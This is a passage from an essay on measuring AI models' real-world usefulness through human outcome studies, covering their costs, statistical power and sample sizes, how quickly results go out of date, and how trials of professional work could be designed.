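| People doing set tasks | Weeks of data collection and modest payments | A few short tasks | Misunderstandings between people and models | Small differences between models, long-term effects |
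| People doing their own work | Months, at professional rates | Usually one profession | Mistaken impressions of speed | People and tasks that avoid the control condition |
| Experts grading deliverables | Slow, at professional rates | Many occupations | Poor professional work | Errors the experts do not check, results in use |

Outcome studies can cost less than people expect. Bean and colleagues paid participants about £2,900 in total, and Mozannar and colleagues gave out about $3,600 in gift cards. Both are well below the estimated $17,160 for expert verdicts on all of Wu and Aji's comparisons, though neither sum includes the researchers' and doctors' time.

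The main limitation is precision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of $n$ people, the true difference has to be at least about

$$2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual results. With 600 responses in each group, the medical study could reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points in choosing the right course of action. Task times in the programming study had a standard deviation of 153 seconds. To detect a 5% difference between two models, or 20 seconds on a 400-second task, researchers would need about 920 programmers for each model, all working for 35 minutes.

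Outcome studies are therefore a poor way to rank ten similar models, but they are better suited to testing whether a model helps at all. A leaderboard cannot show this because it only compares models with one another.

### When new models arrive before the results

A fair criticism of outcome studies is that they are out of date by the time they appear. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, when newer models had already overtaken all three that they tested. METR's estimate of how AI tools affected its original developers changed from a slowdown to a probable speed-up in about a year, so citing the first figure in 2026 as the effect of current tools would have been misleading.

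Much of the delay is avoidable, however. The medical team collected 2,400 responses in less than eight weeks, and most of the remaining 16 months came afterwards. Researchers could publish early results and repeat the study with each important new model. Mozannar and colleagues added GPT-4o to their programming study after its release, using the same website and tasks. That comparison is less reliable because they tested GPT-4o separately from the other models, which a new control group would have solved. Repeating the medical study would also require new scenarios, because the original ones are now public.

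Some findings also stay relevant after the scores are out of date. People will probably still leave out symptoms because they do not know which ones matter, whichever model they consult. A newer model might compensate by asking better questions, but higher exam scores would not show whether it does. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better benchmark results will help real users.

Occasional trials can also show which fast tests are reliable enough to use between trials. In the programming study, the survival of accepted code was a better guide to speed than the acceptance rate, and a company could track it continuously. In the medical study, simulated patients were a poor guide to what real people did, so developers should not rely on them until they have shown that a new version predicts real behaviour.

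Trials of professional work are harder to repeat now that fewer people will work without AI. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and a return to set tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, so they couldn't hold back particular tasks. But people who dislike working without AI would be even harder to recruit, and the trial would have less power to detect an effect.
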